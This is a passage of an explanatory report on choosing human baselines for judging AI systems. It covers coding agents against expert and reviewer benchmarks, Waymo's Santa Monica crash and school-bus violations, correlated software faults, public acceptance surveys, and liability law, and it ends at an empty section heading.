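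The best AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% range from 1.15 to 4.37. The comparison disadvantages the model in one respect, because the researchers averaged its six attempts at each task but used only the best human attempt. The range accounts for chance in the choice of tasks and in the model's runs, but not in the choice of experts, and a different group could have set a higher or lower baseline. If 24 experts had attempted every task, the multiplier would almost certainly be smaller, and the published results don't show whether it would stay above 1.

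The working conditions also matter, because every task came with a quick and reliable way to score each attempt, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of the tasks, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop was not statistically significant, and no experts worked under the harder conditions, so people might have done worse too. However, the average expert attempt cost $9,123, mostly in wages, compared with $282 for Opus 5.5, so a company comparing what it gets for its money would let the model make many more attempts.

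### From ability to review

An AI agent can match an expert's speed and still write code that nobody should use. Software teams normally guard against this by running automated tests on a change and having a second person review it before it joins the main code. A company that wants to drop the review has to decide how good the AI's code must be without it.

Passing automated tests is a much lower standard than passing a maintainer's review. METR (2026) asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 changes that AI agents had written to fix real issues. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each change. They would not have merged about half of the AI changes that passed the automated tests, even after METR allowed for inconsistency among reviewers. Some were just verbose or in the wrong style, but others broke code elsewhere or didn't fix the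 problem. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, so current ones may do better.

METR measured the inconsistency by mixing in 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. The human code already in these projects would therefore fall far short of a rule requiring AI code to satisfy reviewers 95% of the time.

METR therefore divides an agent's merge rate by the human rate of 68%. If maintainers would merge 34% of an agent's changes, its adjusted score is 50%. The human rate comes from only 47 changes, so its Wilson interval runs from about 54% to 80%, and the same agent's adjusted score could be from 43% to 63%.

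The human changes also had an advantage because their writers had usually improved them in response to comments before the projects merged them, whereas the agents had a single try. Comparing finished work with first drafts makes the human baseline a somewhat idealized programmer. That baseline is sensible for code that will ship without review, since nobody will ask for a second draft, but it is too strict for code that a person will review.

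Tests can also be too strict and reject valid solutions. OpenAI warns that this can happen with tests taken from real projects, because their writers wanted to check one particular solution. METR looked for such cases and found one among 27 issues. That is reassuring, although a sample this small is compatible with a true rate as high as 18%.

### The attentive reviewer

A policy that requires human review works only as well as the reviewers do. The number of flaws that reach users is

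flaws shipped = flaws written × share the reviewer misses.

Suppose programmers introduce a serious flaw in 50 of every 1,000 changes, and an AI system does so in 20 of every 1,000. Suppose also that a reviewer who is always attentive misses 20% of flaws, and one hurrying through a long queue misses 60%.

| Who writes the code | Who reviews it | Flaws shipped per 1,000 changes |
|---|---|---|
| Programmer | Attentive reviewer | 10 |
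| Programmer | Hurried reviewer | 30 |
| AI system | Nobody | 20 |
| AI system | Hurried reviewer | 12 |
| AI system | Attentive reviewer | 4 |

The unreviewed AI code is safer than what a team with hurried reviewers now ships, but twice as dangerous as what the team is assumed to ship under its policy. Whether the AI "beats human code" therefore depends on which reviewer the company has in mind. To decide whether to drop review, the company should instead compare the AI's code with and without review. The last two rows show that even the hurried reviewer removes 8 of the AI's 20 flaws, so a company that stops reviewing should be able to say what it gains by leaving those 8 in.

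Real reviewers differ in reliability and speed. When Kwa and colleagues had people score solutions to METR's own issues, the correlations between different reviewers' scores were 88 to 91% for maintainers but only 50 to 60% for contractors. Maintainers took 3.5 minutes per solution, and contractors took 8. A review by someone who doesn't know the project is therefore a weaker safeguard than it appears. Even a maintainer would need nearly six hours to review 100 small changes at 3.5 minutes each, and AI agents can produce that many far more quickly. The more code the agents write, the less the reviewer will be like the attentive reviewer in the policy.

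A company can find out how many flaws its reviewers miss by planting known flaws in some code changes and removing them before release. This has the same drawback as adding extra cancers to a set of mammograms, because people who see flaws often may look for them more carefully. Planting a few flaws at different times of day would show whether tired reviewers miss more.

Security flaws need a separate count because a program can pass all its tests and still let an attacker in. Suppose a programmer adds a feature in 100 lines and an AI system needs 200, and both write one security flaw per 10,000 lines. The AI system then introduces twice as many flaws per feature. Verbose code was one of the faults for which METR's maintainers could reject a change, so a vendor's claim about flaws per line deserves some suspicion. Flaws per feature, weighted by how much damage an attacker could do with each,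 would be a better basis for a threshold.

### No careful and competent programmer

Coding has no legal counterpart to the careful and competent driver. For most software, the company that ships the code decides which human programmer the AI has to match, and may never write that decision down.

The closest thing to a reference programmer is a norm of professional conduct. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models contains one, based on how a conscientious professional would behave in the model's position. This is useful guidance for a model during a task, because no list of rules can cover every situation. As a threshold, it has the same weakness as the British list of careful driving behaviors, since it describes good conduct but sets no limit on how often a system may fall short.

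An employer can make the baseline more concrete by comparing AI systems with its own staff. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six AI models on real tasks from Epoch AI, the research organization that published the results. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, although the two strongest models led its general index of AI capabilities at the time. A system can therefore lead benchmarks and still fall short of an ordinary employee in a particular office.

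The obvious baseline for unreviewed AI code is the company's own record of reviewed human code. Suppose 1% of those human changes later caused a serious problem. If the AI system's first 300 changes cause none, the company can be 95% confident that the system's rate is below 1%, because a system with a 1% rate would get through 300 changes without a problem only about 5% of the time. For a kind of security flaw that appears in one in 10,000 human changes, the company would need about 30,000 changes without the flaw, and enough time for somebody to discover any flaws. A company could reasonably stop reviewing changes to an internal dashboard long before it stopped reviewing changes to its login system.

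### What to report about the humans

Anyone who claims that an AI system codes better than people should describe those people. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, lists details to report about human participants, and the list works just as well for programmers. It covers how many people took part, their qualifications, how the researchers recruited them, how they performed, what resources they had, and how their test differed from the AI's. The table applies the main items to the two sets of baselines.

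| Item | METR's time horizons | *TasteVal* |
|---|---|---|
| Qualifications | Professionals with about five years' experience on average | Researchers with experience related to their task |
| People per task | Varies, and none for 26 of the 31 longest tasks in the January 2026 version | At least two, and about three on average |
| Time allowed | Up to eight paid hours on most tasks | 120 hours, including 40 of computing |
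| Help from AI | Forbidden on most tasks | A coding agent, but no help with designing or interpreting experiments |
| Human attempts that count | Successful ones | The best one |
| AI attempts that count | All | All |

Readers are most likely to miss the last two rows. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)*, researchers should justify summarizing human performance with anything other than the mean or the measure they use for the AI. *TasteVal*'s best-of-several baseline would need such a justification. A fair one is that a laboratory considering handing research decisions to an AI would want to compare the AI with its better researchers.

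The standard also covers tests without human participants, for which researchers should explain why a human comparison was not appropriate or feasible and how they arrived at any expert estimate they used instead. This applies to METR's estimates for its longest tasks, which Kwa and colleagues based partly on how long similar tasks took and partly on informal trial runs, some of them by METR's own staff.

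## What an idealized baseline leaves out

On the morning of 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo taxi hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo compared its car with a model of an attentive human driver and reported that such a driver would have hit her much harder. That may well be true, but the comparison begins when the girl comes into view, so it can't show whether a careful driver would already have been going more slowly.

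### The Santa Monica crash

In March, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates transport accidents, published its preliminary facts in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The empty taxi had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school. It turned left onto 24th Street and drove north at 17 mph, past five vehicles queuing in the opposite lane for a stop sign. The girl got out of the fifth vehicle and hurried across the road in front of it, with a large SUV between her and the approaching taxi. The taxi braked but hit her near its front-right headlight. She fell, walked to the curb, and reported minor injuries.

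The speed limit at that spot was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone ended about 40 feet before it. A car doing 17 mph covers 40 feet in 1.6 seconds.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, opened its own investigation five days after the crash. In *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), it noted that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. It said it would investigate whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" and how Waymo intends its system to behave around schools at drop-off time. By September 2026, the NTSB had not published a probable cause.

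According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety*, the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. The company's "peer-reviewed model" predicts that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. The post doesn't name the model, but the description fits NIEON. An impact at 14 mph carries more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph, so if the model is right, the car's quick braking made the collision much less severe.

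### What a slower approach would have changed

NIEON gives the modeled human the same starting speed and position as the car it replaces, so the modeled human also passes the queue at 17 mph, even if a careful person would have driven differently.

A simple calculation gives some idea of how much that speed mattered. It is only illustrative, because Waymo's post gives neither the modeled driver's response time nor the distance at which the girl came into view. Assume the driver takes 1.0 second to respond and then brakes instantly at 8.3 m/s², the hardest braking NIEON allows. For a car traveling at speed *v*, with response time *r*, braking rate *a* and a child who appears at distance *d*,

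(impact speed)² = *v*² − 2*a*(*d* − *vr*).

If the right-hand side is negative, the car stops in time.

By Waymo's figures, the girl must have appeared about 8.7 m ahead, since a car going 17 mph (7.6 m/s) covers 7.6 m in the second before the driver responds and another 1.1 m while slowing to 14 mph. A driver going 15 mph covers 6.7 m in that second, which leaves 2.0 m for braking and reduces the impact to about 8 mph. A driver going 14 mph has almost 2.5 m left, needs just under 2.4 m to brake, and stops about 10 cm short of her.

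The table repeats the calculation for other response times.

| Driver's response time | Distance at which the girl appears | Impact from 17 mph | Impact from 15 mph | Impact from 14 mph | Impact from 12 mph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 4.9 m | 14 mph | 10 mph | 7 mph | Stops |
| 0.75 s | 6.8 m | 14 mph | 9 mph | 4 mph | Stops |
| 1.0 s | 8.7 m | 14 mph | 8 mph | Stops | Stops |
| 1.5 s | 12.5 m | 14 mph | 5 mph | Stops | Stops |

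The drivers who respond most slowly gain the most from a lower speed because every row has to reproduce Waymo's 14 mph impact. A driver who responds slowly could have hit her at that speed only if she had appeared farther away, and the longer the delay, the more a lower speed reduces the distance the car travels during it.

On the same assumptions, Waymo's two impact speeds imply that its car began to brake about a quarter of a second before the modeled human would have, which cut the impact from 14 mph to 6 mph. With a one-second response, driving 2 mph slower would have cut the human's impact from 14 mph to 8 mph, nearly as large a reduction as the faster reaction produced. If the Waymo car had reacted just as quickly while driving at 15 mph, it would have stopped between about half a meter and one and a half meters short of the girl, depending on which row of the table is right.

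Real brakes take a moment to reach full force, which has much the same effect as a slightly longer response time. The calculation also treats the girl as standing still. She crossed from the taxi's left and collided with its right-hand headlight, so she had almost got past it. A car that arrived a fraction of a second later might have missed her.

### Caution before the danger is visible

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, raised this objection about a week after the crash. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, he argues that a robotaxi should be compared with a careful and competent driver who adjusts to the risks of a place before anything goes wrong. It is ordinary for a child to step out between cars on a school street at drop-off time, and a careful driver expects it.

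Koopman applies the same reasoning to a crash six days earlier, when a taxi run by another company, Zoox, struck a car door as someone opened it. Zoox said the contact was unavoidable. But if the other driver had just parked on a busy shopping street, a careful person might have slowed down or moved over in case the door opened. Koopman accepts that models like NIEON are useful but says they don't by themselves cover a driver's failure to react to a risky setting.

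Quick reactions are only part of safe driving. In Axios' *Robot vs. human*, Koopman points out that young drivers have faster reflexes than old ones and much worse safety records. Reacting quickly can even make a driver less safe. *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025), by the researchers behind ReD, tests a version of its driver model without the mechanism that makes it wait for evidence to build up. When an oncoming car drifted into its lane, this version braked very early. By the time it was clear which way to swerve, the modeled car had stopped and could no longer move aside.

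Waymo's researchers never claimed that NIEON measures anticipation. Scanlon and colleagues say they studied only collision avoidance, and Kusano and colleagues describe their pass rule as "responder-only". But Waymo overstated the result in its post about Santa Monica, where it called the lower impact speed "a demonstration of the material safety benefit of the Waymo Driver". The model supports the narrower claim that, once the girl was visible, the car slowed sooner than it would have with an attentive person driving.

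ReD might close the gap, since Waymo says it can model anticipation. Engineers could start it at the stop sign by the school and see how fast it drives past the queue. The published tests involve only other vehicles, though, so the engineers would first have to build into ReD some expectation that a child might be standing behind an SUV. Its speed would then depend on how heavily they weighed a small chance of hitting a child against arriving a few seconds later, so they would still have to decide how much caution is proper.

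A more general reply is that anyone can say after a crash that the car should have been slower. *Better Than Whom?* (2026), from the newsletter Changing Lanes, takes this problem seriously, because no system could ever be found blameless if every collision counted as proof of too little care. Professional drivers also differ in how they pass a school, and people don't conclude that one of them must be wrong. But *Better Than Whom?* considers the reply weak in this case, because any experienced driver recognizes a crossing guard, double-parked cars and children on the sidewalk as cues before any crash.

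Still, someone has to decide how slowly the car should drive. Suppose an automated car responds in 0.75 seconds and brakes at 8.3 m/s². It can stop for a child who appears 5 m ahead only if it is going about 11 mph or slower, and for a child 3 m ahead only at about 7 mph or slower. A taxi slow enough to stop for every child would be too slow to be useful, so engineers can't build to a demand for "appropriate caution" unless it specifies a distance or a speed.

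Changing Lanes proposes fixed rules for settings that people can specify in advance, such as school zones during operating hours, construction sites, and the streets around a stadium before and after a match. The Santa Monica crash shows how carefully a regulator would have to word them. A rule tied to the posted 15 mph zone would not have applied, because the zone ended 40 feet before the crash site. The crash would have been covered by a rule that applied within a set distance of a school at drop-off time whenever stopped vehicles blocked the car's view between them.

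Regulators could also avoid hindsight by recording how fast robotaxis and human drivers pass the same school at 8:30 on ordinary mornings, when nobody runs out, and comparing the robotaxis with the more cautious drivers. Such data would also test Koopman's assumption that a careful driver would have been going slower than 17 mph, which is plausible but needs evidence. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* quotes William Riggs making the opposite point, that Waymo's cars keep to the speed limit while many people in school zones do not.

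Fixed rules can't cover every setting. Where they don't, Changing Lanes proposes requiring operators to disclose what the system perceived and how it responded. Missy Cummings, a former NHTSA adviser quoted by Axios, similarly wanted Waymo to release its video, which might show what the girl was doing before she emerged. The newsletter warns that explanations after each crash can become unwritten rules, and that companies may then avoid busy streets altogether. It therefore says regulators should state in advance that a bad outcome doesn't automatically mean the system was at fault. It gives less weight to the complaint that nobody inspects a human driver's thoughts, since investigators would do so if they could.

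### Stopped school buses

A baseline built from collisions also doesn't penalize a system for breaking the law if nobody gets hurt. In the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove past them while the arm was still out.

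Waymo explained the cause in the recall notice it filed with NHTSA that December, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software had long included features that kept the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus would sometimes calculate that it was blocking the bus and should move. All 3,067 recalled cars had the defect. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions, and it installed a fix between 5 and 17 November.

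School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that the violations continued, and that by mid-January 2026 the Austin school district had counted 24 and asked Waymo to stay off the roads while the district's buses were carrying students. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) gives a lower count of 19 for Austin and another six for Atlanta. In one Austin case, the car drove on while a student was crossing the street.

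In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles because most of the school bus incidents it had identified happened after Waymo said its software fix was complete. The query does not establish that the fix failed. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that NHTSA has kept the total number of incidents confidential and that Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

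Crash records are a poor way to find such a problem. Suppose, for illustration, that a car hits a child in one of every 10,000 illegal passes of a school bus. A fleet with 24 violations would then average 0.0024 collisions, so its crash record would almost certainly look the same as that of a fleet that always stopped. Tests against NIEON would be no better, since they start from situations in which someone has to brake or swerve urgently.

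Human drivers break this rule too. In *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the NTSB describes a bus that stopped in Austin on 12 January with its lights flashing and its arms out. A Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Four human drivers then passed the bus. The Waymo car sent a remote assistant in Michigan a prompt about whether this was a school bus with active signals, and the assistant answered "No". The car drove on, and a fifth human driver followed it.

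On that occasion, a person gave the wrong answer. Engineers remove human lapses from the reference driver, but an automated system that relies on remote helpers is still subject to them, and a test of the software alone won't measure them.

Waymo and Koopman disagree about whether Waymo's cars obey the rule more often than people do. Koopman quotes the company as confident that its safety performance around school buses is better than human drivers', and replies that the available data suggest it is perhaps ten times worse, but doesn't show the calculation. Settling the dispute would require dividing each group's violations by the number of stopped buses it met. The Austin bus carried cameras that photograph cars passing its stop arm, so a school district could at least count the human violations.

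A system that illegally passes one stopped bus in 100 might do better than the average driver in a city where people often ignore the rule against passing. It would still do worse than the drivers described in the British draft principles, who follow the rules and would pass none. A regulator who uses those drivers as the baseline should count violations separately from crashes, because the standard requires obeying the law and a low crash rate can't make up for breaking it.

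### Lapses peculiar to machines

Modelers know which human lapses to remove from an idealized driver, but they have no comparable list of machine lapses. Waymo's engineers relied partly on databases of human crashes to choose test scenarios, and those databases probably include few drivers who stopped for a school bus and then pulled away to get out of its path.

Other recalls have involved failures that would be unusual for an attentive driver. In May 2026, NHTSA (2026) acknowledged a recall of 3,791 Waymo vehicles whose software could slow for standing water on a higher-speed road and then drive into it. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that on 30 November the company recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, after some had entered closed freeway lanes or failed to stay stopped when a police officer signaled them to. People sometimes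 do these things too, but usually because they are distracted, drunk or taking a chance, and those explanations apply to neither an idealized driver nor the software.

General-purpose AI models show the same unevenness on a larger scale. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. One shows a group of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front are not steaming. The questions come in families of four closely related versions, to check whether a model that gets one right also gets the others right.

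The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but their average score fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and related versions of each question. If consistency means four right answers out of four, a model with an independent 97% chance on each would succeed 0.97⁴ = 89% of the time, slightly more than the measured score. The models' errors were therefore scattered across many kinds of question. If each model had always failed the same few families of questions and always passed the rest, its consistent score would have stayed near 97%.

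The top models also gave at least one right answer in every family of questions. They evidently could answer each kind, so their errors look more like lapses than gaps in skill, as when a person who can count mugs sometimes miscounts them. Assessors have a fair idea of when a person will slip, for example late in a night shift, and can remove those hours from the human record or test for them. Nobody can yet predict a model's lapses that well.

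Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with perception than with text. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 questions about images, also found consistent weaknesses on visual tasks that people do easily. Neither test involved driving software, which has specialized sensors and training, so the percentages don't apply to robotaxis. They are more relevant to a hospital or an office that wants a general-purpose model to read documents and images without supervision. People also get easy questions wrong, and these scores don't show that a careful person would be more consistent than the best models.

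Small lapses matter most in long tasks. If an agent has to read 20 items correctly to finish a job and gets each one right 97% of the time, it will finish without an error only 54% of the time. A person with the same error rate might notice more of their errors along the way, but a comparison based on single questions doesn't measure whether they do.

An assessor can test for these lapses by presenting each case several times with harmless changes. For example, the assessor could give a radiology system the original scan, a slightly cropped copy, a brighter copy, and a scan of the same patient from a different machine, and count the case as correct only if all four answers were right. The assessor would need to test the human readers the same way, because otherwise the system would be held to a stricter standard.

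### One fault in a thousand cars

An idealized baseline expressed as crashes per mile doesn't capture whether failures are independent or shared. Human drivers make their mistakes separately, so one driver falling asleep doesn't make others do the same. A fleet of automated cars runs the same software, so a single fault can be present in all of them. Both kinds of failure can produce the same average crash rate.

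If 1,000 human drivers each have an independent 1% chance of crashing once in a given year, the expected number of crashes is 10 a year. The expected number is also 10 a year for 1,000 identical cars whose shared software has a 1% chance each year of developing a fault that makes every car crash once.

| | 1,000 independent drivers | 1,000 cars with shared software |
|---|---|---|
| Expected crashes per year | 10 | 10 |
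| Most years | About 4 to 17 | 0 |
| One year in 100 | About 18 or more | 1,000 |
| Chance of a year with no crashes | 1 in 23,000 | 99% |

Both columns have the same expected number of crashes, but the harm may still differ. A city's hospitals can treat ten injured people over a year far better than 1,000 in a week. The victims of a shared fault may also be similar to one another. The school-bus defect, for example, endangered children getting on and off buses in every city where the software ran.

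Shared faults also make a good record less informative. An official who watches the 1,000 human drivers for ten years will see roughly 100 crashes, enough to estimate their crash rate to within about 20%. In the same period, there is a 90% chance that the official will see no crashes in the automated fleet, and could easily conclude from this that the cars are perfectly safe. The usual formulas for confidence intervals assume that crashes happen independently, so they understate the uncertainty when one fault could cause many of them.

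The school-bus defect is a milder real example. According to NHTSA, Waymo's system had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025. The 20 August release introduced the defect, so even a good earlier record couldn't have revealed it.

Identical software can also be an advantage if the company responds fast enough, because it can correct a shared fault everywhere at once, which nobody can do with human drivers. If the crashes in the example came one at a time and the company took every car off the road after the fifth, there would be 5 crashes in a bad year instead of 1,000, and the expected number would fall from 10 a year to 0.05.

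That advantage disappears if the fault affects many cars at once, as it might when a storm floods roads across a city. It also depends on how quickly the company notices the fault and whether the repair works. In its recall notice, Waymo dates the first known school-bus event to 22 September 2025 and the end of the repair to 17 November, eight weeks later. The fleet was then driving two million miles a week, so it could have covered as much as 16 million miles in that time. The 2026 query shows that regulators doubt the repair was adequate.

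Similar problems can arise in medicine and coding. If a radiologist overlooks a tumor, another radiologist may catch it at the next screening, but if the hospital uses the same software each time, the software may miss it again. A single coding model can write the same security flaw into programs at hundreds of companies, and an attacker who finds it once can then use it against all of them instead of having to find a separate flaw in each.

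Regulators can limit the harm from a shared fault by restricting how many cars may run a new release at first. Waymo already introduces releases gradually, but this doesn't always expose a fault early. The August release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and the first known school-bus event came about a week later. The few cars that ran the release first may not have encountered enough school buses to reveal the fault.

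An assessor can calculate how many encounters a test needs. For a 95% chance of seeing a fault that appears at one stopped school bus in 200, the test cars must meet about 600 stopped buses. A hundred cars that each meet two a week would take three weeks in term time. In the summer holidays they would meet almost none, however far they drove. A rule for new releases should therefore count relevant encounters as well as miles.

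## Deciding whether beating the baseline is enough to deploy

Suppose an automated car crashes less often than a driver who never tires, drinks or looks away. An official can reasonably conclude that the car drives well. But to decide whether to allow it on public roads, the official must also judge two things that no comparison with a human, however idealized, can settle: how much risk other people should have to accept from a machine, and who will be held responsible for the crashes that still happen.

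### How safe people want automated cars to be

Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, approached the question indirectly with 499 people in China. Some rated risks from human-driven traffic, such as one death a year for every 10,000 people, and others rated the same risks from self-driving traffic. The researchers compared how the share of people who accepted a risk fell in each group as the risk rose. For the same share to accept both kinds of traffic, self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe, with 75 to 80% fewer deaths.

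Liu, Wang and Vincent, in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, repeated the survey in South Korea and got a similar result for deaths. For injuries, the South Korean participants wanted self-driving cars to be 4 times as safe, compared with 2.4 times for the Chinese participants.

These ratios are more useful than the absolute levels of risk people said they would accept. Half of the South Korean participants would accept human driving only if it killed no more than about 1 person in 100,000 a year, but the real figure was 8.5. In China, the real figure was about 90 times the level that half the participants would accept. People in both countries use the roads anyway, so their survey answers are a poor guide to the risk they will accept in order to travel.

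Liu, Wang and Vincent also asked young South Koreans to imagine a taxi ride. Their willingness to ride averaged about 6 out of 10 with a human driver of average safety, 4.6 with an equally safe self-driving taxi, and 5.6 with a self-driving taxi five times as safe. The 5.6 was not significantly below the score for the human driver, and the researchers regard this as support for their four-to-five figure. But they tested no multiple between one and five, so a taxi three times as safe might have scored as well.

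Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, asked 1,745 Americans what share of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. The median answer was 66%. Only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver, and people who rated their own driving more highly demanded a safer car.

More than half of all drivers can crash less often than average, because a few drivers who crash often push the average up. A second survey avoided this problem by asking 896 people to rank themselves against other drivers. The median respondent claimed to be safer than 76% of other drivers, so at least half of the respondents put themselves in the safest quarter.

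A third study by Shariff and colleagues, with 1,925 people, casts some doubt on the idea that people reject a car slightly better than average because they think it would drive worse than they do. Half of the participants first read that most people overrate themselves, and they ranked their own driving at about the 61st percentile, compared with the 73rd for the others. They also demanded less of a human driver, but not significantly less of a self-driving car. People evidently have other reasons to distrust self-driving cars, so telling them that they overrate their own driving may not change their minds.

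None of these studies tested whether people would accept a car that beats an idealized driver, but judging by their results, many probably would not. Goodall estimates that sober, attentive drivers crash a third less often than average, while the median American in the first survey claimed to crash 66% less often. Most of those respondents would therefore think they drive better than a car that only just beat Goodall's driver. Waymo's reported 82% reduction in injury crashes exceeds both that 66% and the 75 to 80% from the Asian surveys, although those surveys concerned deaths, for which Waymo has too little data.

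British research came closer to testing a demanding baseline. Csuvar and colleagues discussed careful and competent driving with 84 people at six workshops for residents of Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk. The share of those surveyed who thought it a reasonable benchmark for automated vehicles rose from 38% before the workshops to 73% afterward. Much of the change seems to have come from a graph that placed the careful and competent driver above the average driver, because participants accepted the benchmark only once they understood this.

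When the researchers described a crash, participants said that a careful and competent driver would have avoided it, and they rarely found mitigating circumstances. The driver they had in mind was close to perfect, though one participant argued for giving automated cars the leniency that people give human drivers. If an official announces that a car is as safe as a careful and competent driver, many people may therefore take this as a promise that the car won't crash.

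Participants also cared who had assessed the car. Asked which evidence they would trust most, 35 of the 84 chose independent certification or audits, 16 chose real-world safety outcomes, and 11 chose a comparison with a careful and competent driver. The sample was small and unrepresentative, but the gap is wide. A favorable comparison with an idealized human will probably persuade more people if an independent body has run it.

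Officials don't have to adopt the figure the public prefers. Shariff and colleagues say policymakers should understand the public's biases without sharing the more irrational ones. Liu, Wang and Vincent don't intend their figures for immediate use in regulation, because a strict rule could keep life-saving cars off the road. Pedestrians can't opt out of robotaxis the way a distrustful passenger can, so officials should give particular weight to what people outside the car will accept, which the American surveys did not ask about.

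### Blame for a single crash

The public may care less about the total number of crashes than about how a particular one happens. Shariff and colleagues describe an experiment in which people chose between two vaccines. One had a 2% chance of not working. The other had a 1% chance of not working and a 0.01% chance of causing harm. Participants chose the first, although its total risk was about twice as high. A car is like the second vaccine if it prevents many ordinary crashes but occasionally causes one that no attentive person would have caused.

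People also seem to judge an automated car more harshly than a human driver. In *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust*, a study of simulated crashes, participants blamed automated vehicles more than human-driven ones in five of six scenarios. Rachlinski and Wistrich (2022) tested more than 900 trial judges, who assigned more liability to a self-driving car than to a human-driven one in identical circumstances and regarded the same injuries as more serious when a self-driving car had caused them.

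The official who approved the car may get some of the blame for a crash. In *Who is to blame for crashes involving autonomous vehicles?*, 396 people assigned blame for crashes in which a vehicle hit a pedestrian. When the vehicle was fully automated, they put little blame on its user and a lot on the manufacturer and the government, and they blamed the government more when the crash was severe.

Studies disagree about whom people blame when a person and a machine share control. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars* reports that people mostly blamed the human, while research described by the Society for Risk Analysis found that people put more blame on the automated system and its manufacturer. The results for driverless cars may therefore not apply to medicine or coding, where a doctor or programmer usually works alongside the system.

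### Negligence and the idealized driver

In a negligence case, the court asks whether the defendant took the care a reasonable person would have taken on that occasion. A driver who runs a red light after 30 years without a crash is still liable for any injuries that result. For the same reason, a company whose self-driving fleet has 80% fewer crashes than human drivers can't use that record to excuse a crash a reasonable driver would have avoided.

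Koopman thinks companies face the same difficulty with the public. He argues that they have to show, crash by crash, that their cars are "better than a human driver", because good statistics alone won't win acceptance. He thinks the first death that is clearly Waymo's fault would threaten the company's existence, and perhaps the whole industry's.

The reasonable person is already a somewhat idealized human. Almost all drivers sometimes glance at a phone, but a court won't excuse one who hits someone while doing it, and English courts hold even a learner to the standard of a competent driver. Once an emergency has begun, the legal standard is therefore fairly close to NIEON. Before the emergency, the two differ because a reasonable driver also anticipates danger, which NIEON doesn't model.

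Koopman and William Widen, a law professor, have proposed that a computer driver should owe other road users the same duty of care as a human driver. If it drove in a way that would be negligent for a person, the manufacturer would be liable. Under ordinary product liability law, someone hurt by an automated car may have to prove that its software was defective, which can require expensive experts and access to the company's code. Under the proposal, they would only have to show that the car drove negligently, for example by running a red light.

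Strict liability would go further and make the manufacturer pay for the harm its cars cause, whether or not a human would have done better. Courts would no longer have to decide what a hypothetical driver would have done. Manufacturers would also have a reason to exceed human performance. Suppose a fleet has 100 crashes a year, each doing $100,000 of harm, and a careful human would have avoided 30 of them. Under the human standard, the manufacturer pays for those 30, or $3 million. Now suppose an upgrade costing $2 million a year would prevent 25 of the other 70 crashes, and so $2.5 million of harm. The manufacturer would gain nothing from the upgrade under the human standard, because it doesn't pay for those crashes. Under strict liability, the upgrade would save it $500,000 a year after its cost.

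The main drawback is that a safer technology could cost more to insure, which would slow its spread. In the same example, suppose human drivers would have had 200 crashes over the same distance and been at fault in 90. They or their insurers would pay $9 million, while a manufacturer that had to pay for every crash would owe $10 million for a fleet with half as many crashes. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by letting manufacturers recover money from other drivers who were at fault. A 2018 law in Great Britain takes a similar approach to compensating victims. The insurer pays people hurt in an accident that an automated car causes while driving itself, and can then seek the money from whoever was responsible.

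Courts know how to apply the human standard, and it treats people and machines alike. But under this standard, a manufacturer has no financial reason to make its cars safer than a careful human driver. A regulator that wants cars to keep getting safer would then have to require further improvements.

### How malpractice differs

Courts usually judge a doctor by what competent doctors in the same specialty do, and rely on other doctors as expert witnesses. In England, a doctor generally has a defense if a responsible body of medical opinion supports the treatment. The law therefore doesn't require a family doctor to match a panel of specialists. An AI system that matched such a panel would be well above the legal standard on average, but a patient might still have a claim if the system made a mistake that no competent doctor would make.

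It would also be harder to prove what harm the mistake had caused. A pedestrian may have been healthy until the car hit her, but a patient whose cancer the software missed was already ill and usually has to show that an earlier diagnosis would have helped. The patient may also sue the clinician who made the final decision, for trusting the software or for ignoring it. As more doctors use such systems, courts may start to consider it negligent to practice without one. A comparator based on professional practice would then become more demanding without any change in the law.

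### What regulators require besides a human comparison

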